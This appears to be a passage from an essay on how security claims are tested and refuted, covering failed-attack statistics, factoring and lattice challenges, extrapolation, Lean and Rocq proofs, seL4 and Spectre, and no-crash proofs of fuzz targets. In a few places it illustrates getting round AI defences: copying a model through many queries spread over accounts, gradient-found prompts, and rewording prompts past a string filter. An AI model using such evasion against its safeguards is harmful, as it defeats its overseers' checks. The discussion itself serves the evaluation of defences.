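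Proofs don't solve the problem, because a proof only shows what follows from its premises. Proving that a measure is necessary requires assuming that attackers can do something, such as obtain a company's file of scrambled passwords. If they can't, no observation will reveal the mistake. An assumption that attackers *cannot* do something is easier to test, since one successful attack would refute it.

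People keep adding measures to the list of supposedly necessary ones as new attacks appear, and no evidence ever removes any. For example, security experts tell people to use a different strong password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 random bits: 4,000 for the passwords and 525 for matching them to accounts.

The argument depends on the claim having no end date. Observation can settle a claim that a system will survive until the end of 2030, but only after people have decided whether to use it, and the system may survive only because nobody attacked it. Observation can also test whether a measure improves outcomes, if its supporters specify when the difference should appear. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, such a test would probably need several years of data on millions of users.

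### How an attack refutes a complexity claim

A complexity claim gives conditions that are meant to guarantee that every attack takes at least a stated amount of computation. A single attack that meets the conditions but takes less computation refutes the claim. For example, the signature scheme MQDSS was designed so that any attack would take at least $2^{128}$ steps, but one attack takes only $2^{95}$.

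Nobody could run that attack in full, because it would take about 1,300 years at $10^{18}$ steps a second. The refutation therefore relies on a calculation of how many steps the attack takes, and others have to check that calculation as they would any other argument.

If the claim allows a small chance of success, a single break might be luck. Suppose the claim is that attackers have at most a one in a million chance against each randomly chosen key, and an attack breaks two keys out of ten. If the claim were true, the chance of this would be at most about one in 22 billion.

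The bound for the secret trigger is different because it is a theorem with no hardness assumption. If its proof is correct, no attack inside its model can contradict it, so an apparent break would show that the real system doesn't match the model. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, make the general point that mathematics gives certainty about whatever fits its definitions, but only observation can show whether a real system fits them.

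A vague claim cannot be refuted. Suppose a company says that "no realistic attacker" can copy its model. If somebody copies it with five billion queries, the company can reply that no realistic attacker would send so many, and if somebody else spreads the queries over a thousand accounts, it can reply that this violates its terms of service. As long as the company can keep adding such exceptions, no attack will ever refute the claim. Herley's example of such a vague condition is "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", which nobody can ever show has been met.

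The attacker's access, resources and winning condition should be fixed before anyone attacks the defence. A claim can then be as narrow as its author likes, because users can see in advance what it leaves out.

### What failed attacks are worth

Failed attacks show what particular people could not do with particular methods and a certain amount of effort. If each random try succeeds with probability $p$, then $N$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds about $3/N$. So if 10,000 randomly generated prompts all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.03 per cent. But at a rate just under that, an attacker who sent a million such prompts would still succeed almost 300 times. The limit also doesn't apply to prompts an attacker finds in other ways, such as by following gradients.

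How much we learn when experts fail to find a shortcut through a defence depends on how likely they were to find one if it existed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a shortcut exists, and any one team would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it in a month. After one team fails, the probability of a shortcut falls to 41 per cent. After ten teams fail independently, it is about 3 per cent. If all ten ran the same published attack, the last nine failures would add little evidence.

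Readers can't estimate that 30 per cent unless the report describes the methods, targets and effort, as CIRG asks AI companies to do for cryptography. For example, the designers of the image watermark relied on a trained classifier's failure to spot the mark. But neural networks are known to be bad at finding hidden parity patterns, so this failure provided almost no evidence.

### Challenges with fixed parameters

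A public challenge gives everyone the same target and a clear test of success. In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of large numbers, each the product of two primes, and invited people to factor them. In February 2020 a team from France and the United States factored RSA-250, which has 250 digits (829 bits), using about 2,700 core-years.

The Technical University of Darmstadt runs a similar contest for lattices. It publishes random lattices and accepts any vector whose length is at most 5 per cent above the estimated length of the shortest one. In 2021 three researchers solved a 180-dimensional instance in 52 days on one machine with four graphics processors. The InstaHide challenge set no numerical threshold for accepting a solution.

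A challenge result is a lower bound on what attackers can do, because someone with a better method may prefer to keep it secret, especially if the prize is small. RSA Laboratories once offered \$200,000 for factoring a 2,048-bit number, but the ability to factor such numbers would be worth far more to a criminal or an intelligence agency.

Challenges also test only the underlying problem, not the systems built on it. A signature scheme based on factoring can be insecure even if factoring is hard. The Darmstadt lattices described here have no special symmetry, so results on them don't show how well module lattices resist attacks that exploit their symmetry.

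### Extrapolating from small sizes

Researchers can also measure how much computation an attack takes at several small sizes, fit a curve and extend it to the size in use. The team that factored RSA-250 had earlier factored RSA-240, which has 795 bits, in about 900 core-years on comparable processors. The extra 34 bits roughly tripled the work. If every further 34 bits tripled it again, the work would grow exponentially.

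However, theory predicts slower growth for the method they used, the number field sieve. To factor a number $N$, it takes about

$$e^{\,1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}}$$

steps, leaving out smaller factors. The next table extends both curves from the RSA-250 result.

| Size in bits | Measured core-years | Tripling every 34 bits | Sieve formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 900 | 900 | 1,000 |
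| 829 | 2,700 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 1,024 | | 1.5 million | 540,000 |
| 2,048 | | 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

Both curves fit the two measurements well, but at 2,048 bits they differ by a factor of about half a million. A defender who assumed exponential growth from only these measurements would greatly overestimate the computation an attack needs. Measurements over a wider range of sizes would help distinguish the curves. AI defences seldom have a formula to compare measurements with, and a larger model usually differs from a smaller one in training as well as size.

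A new method can make even a good fit irrelevant. In 1977, *Scientific American* published a 129-digit number with an estimate that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994, volunteers finished factoring it after about eight months, using an algorithm that was unknown in 1977. Small tests may also miss a method that outperforms others only at large sizes. For example, measurements at the sizes in use would not reveal the advantage that Anthropic's quantum attack on module lattices has at much larger sizes.

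### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a person or an AI system writes definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small component called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the author claims, and that the real system satisfies the statement's conditions.

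Small details can change what a statement means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 50 − 100 is 0. Suppose a designer proves that every attacker who makes at most $b - 100$ queries fails, and a developer applies the theorem with $b = 50$. The theorem is true, but it covers only attackers who make no queries.

The Lean statement for OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, which Szeider checked, has a weaker bound than the paper. That bound is still subexponential, so Lean's check is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the paper's stronger bound depends on the written proof.

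Checking that a formal statement matches the claim is easier when experts have already agreed on a formal version. When Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, a large shared library of Lean mathematics. A new claim about an AI defence usually has no such reference, so people have to read the definitions. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing definitions and statements for human auditors was harder than writing the proofs.

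This still leaves much less to read than the full proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those 26,000 lines in 260 hours, while the proofs would take 65,000 hours.

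Faults can also come from components that a library depends on. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the firm Cryspen over a bug in a low-level component of its ML-KEM and ML-DSA libraries. Symbolic Software concedes that Cryspen's distinction between that component and the libraries was technically accurate, but points out that users still got corrupted results. Cryspen replies in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it has always explained what it verifies and under which assumptions, but that it is revising its documentation to make this clearer.

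### seL4 and Spectre

The best-known example of a gap between a proof and a system is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs apart. In 2013, researchers proved that seL4 enforces rules about which programs may receive information from which others. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of code and the proof at 200,000. In 2017, researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in the processors that such software runs on.

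To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and runs the next steps early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched may stay in its cache, a small, fast memory. Suppose those steps looked up entry number $s$ in a table of 256 entries, where $s$ is a secret. An attacker who can time a read of each entry can learn $s$, because entry $s$ will be faster to read than the others.

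Böhme writes that Spectre violated seL4's confidentiality guarantee. Secrets could leak, so this is true of confidentiality in the ordinary sense, but Spectre did not violate the theorem. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the proof covers information passed through the kernel's storage but not through timing, and that the hardware model leaves out some channels. The original researchers had also excluded fine-grained timing before Spectre was discovered. Still, a user who read only that seL4 had "proved confidentiality" would have been misled.

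Researchers are now also trying to verify protection against timing channels. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, explains that these channels arise because merely accessing memory changes the processor's internal state. In a separate paper, Sison (2026) points out that the proofs don't yet establish everything developers would expect from seL4's reference manual.

Böhme recommends treating each attack as a counterexample and using it to improve both the system and the method that failed to protect it. This is a reasonable way to narrow the gap, but nobody can know when the list of properties is complete. It also resembles the one-way growth that Herley criticises, since attacks add requirements but never remove them. Herley considers this less serious for formal verification because most of the effort comes only once, whereas users have to follow password rules every day.

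### A guarantee for every input under 64 megabytes

A proof about a finite set of inputs can avoid asymptotics and hardness assumptions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs build on fuzz testing, in which a program runs a library on huge numbers of partly random inputs to find crashes. Claude proved that certain fuzz-test programs cannot crash on any permitted input, and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

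EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions, which the next table sets beside what they exclude.

| Condition | Not covered |
|---|---|
| 239 specified entry points | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded, self-contained programs for RISC-V processors | Multi-threaded programs and versions for other processors |
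| Linux as modelled, with a fixed memory budget | Real systems that behave differently |
| Normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion | Wrong answers that cause none of these |

There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs under 64 MB, so testing can cover only a negligible fraction of them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

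The guarantee is also easy to test, because a single 10 MB file that crashed one of the 239 programs under the stated conditions would refute it. If the file crashed the program on a real RISC-V machine but not in the model, the model would be at fault.

This works partly because "exits without a crash" has an exact definition. A similar proof about a language model would need a substitute for "never gives harmful advice", which has no exact definition. For example, a developer could prove that a filter blocks every prompt under 10,000 characters that contains a string from a fixed list. The guarantee would hold, but an attacker could evade the filter by rewording the prompt.

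The condition about the processor excludes most users. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different standard library, glibc. The same source code then produces quite different machine code. A routine that compares two strings takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version, but 316 in the glibc version for the processor Leip's team used.

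Leip's team has proved a security property of a complete x86 program that uses glibc. The proof assumes one specific processor, no outside interference with the program, and that certain memory requests to the operating system always succeed. It guarantees how a run ends only if the program completes glibc's start-up code, and it does not rule out a crash before then.
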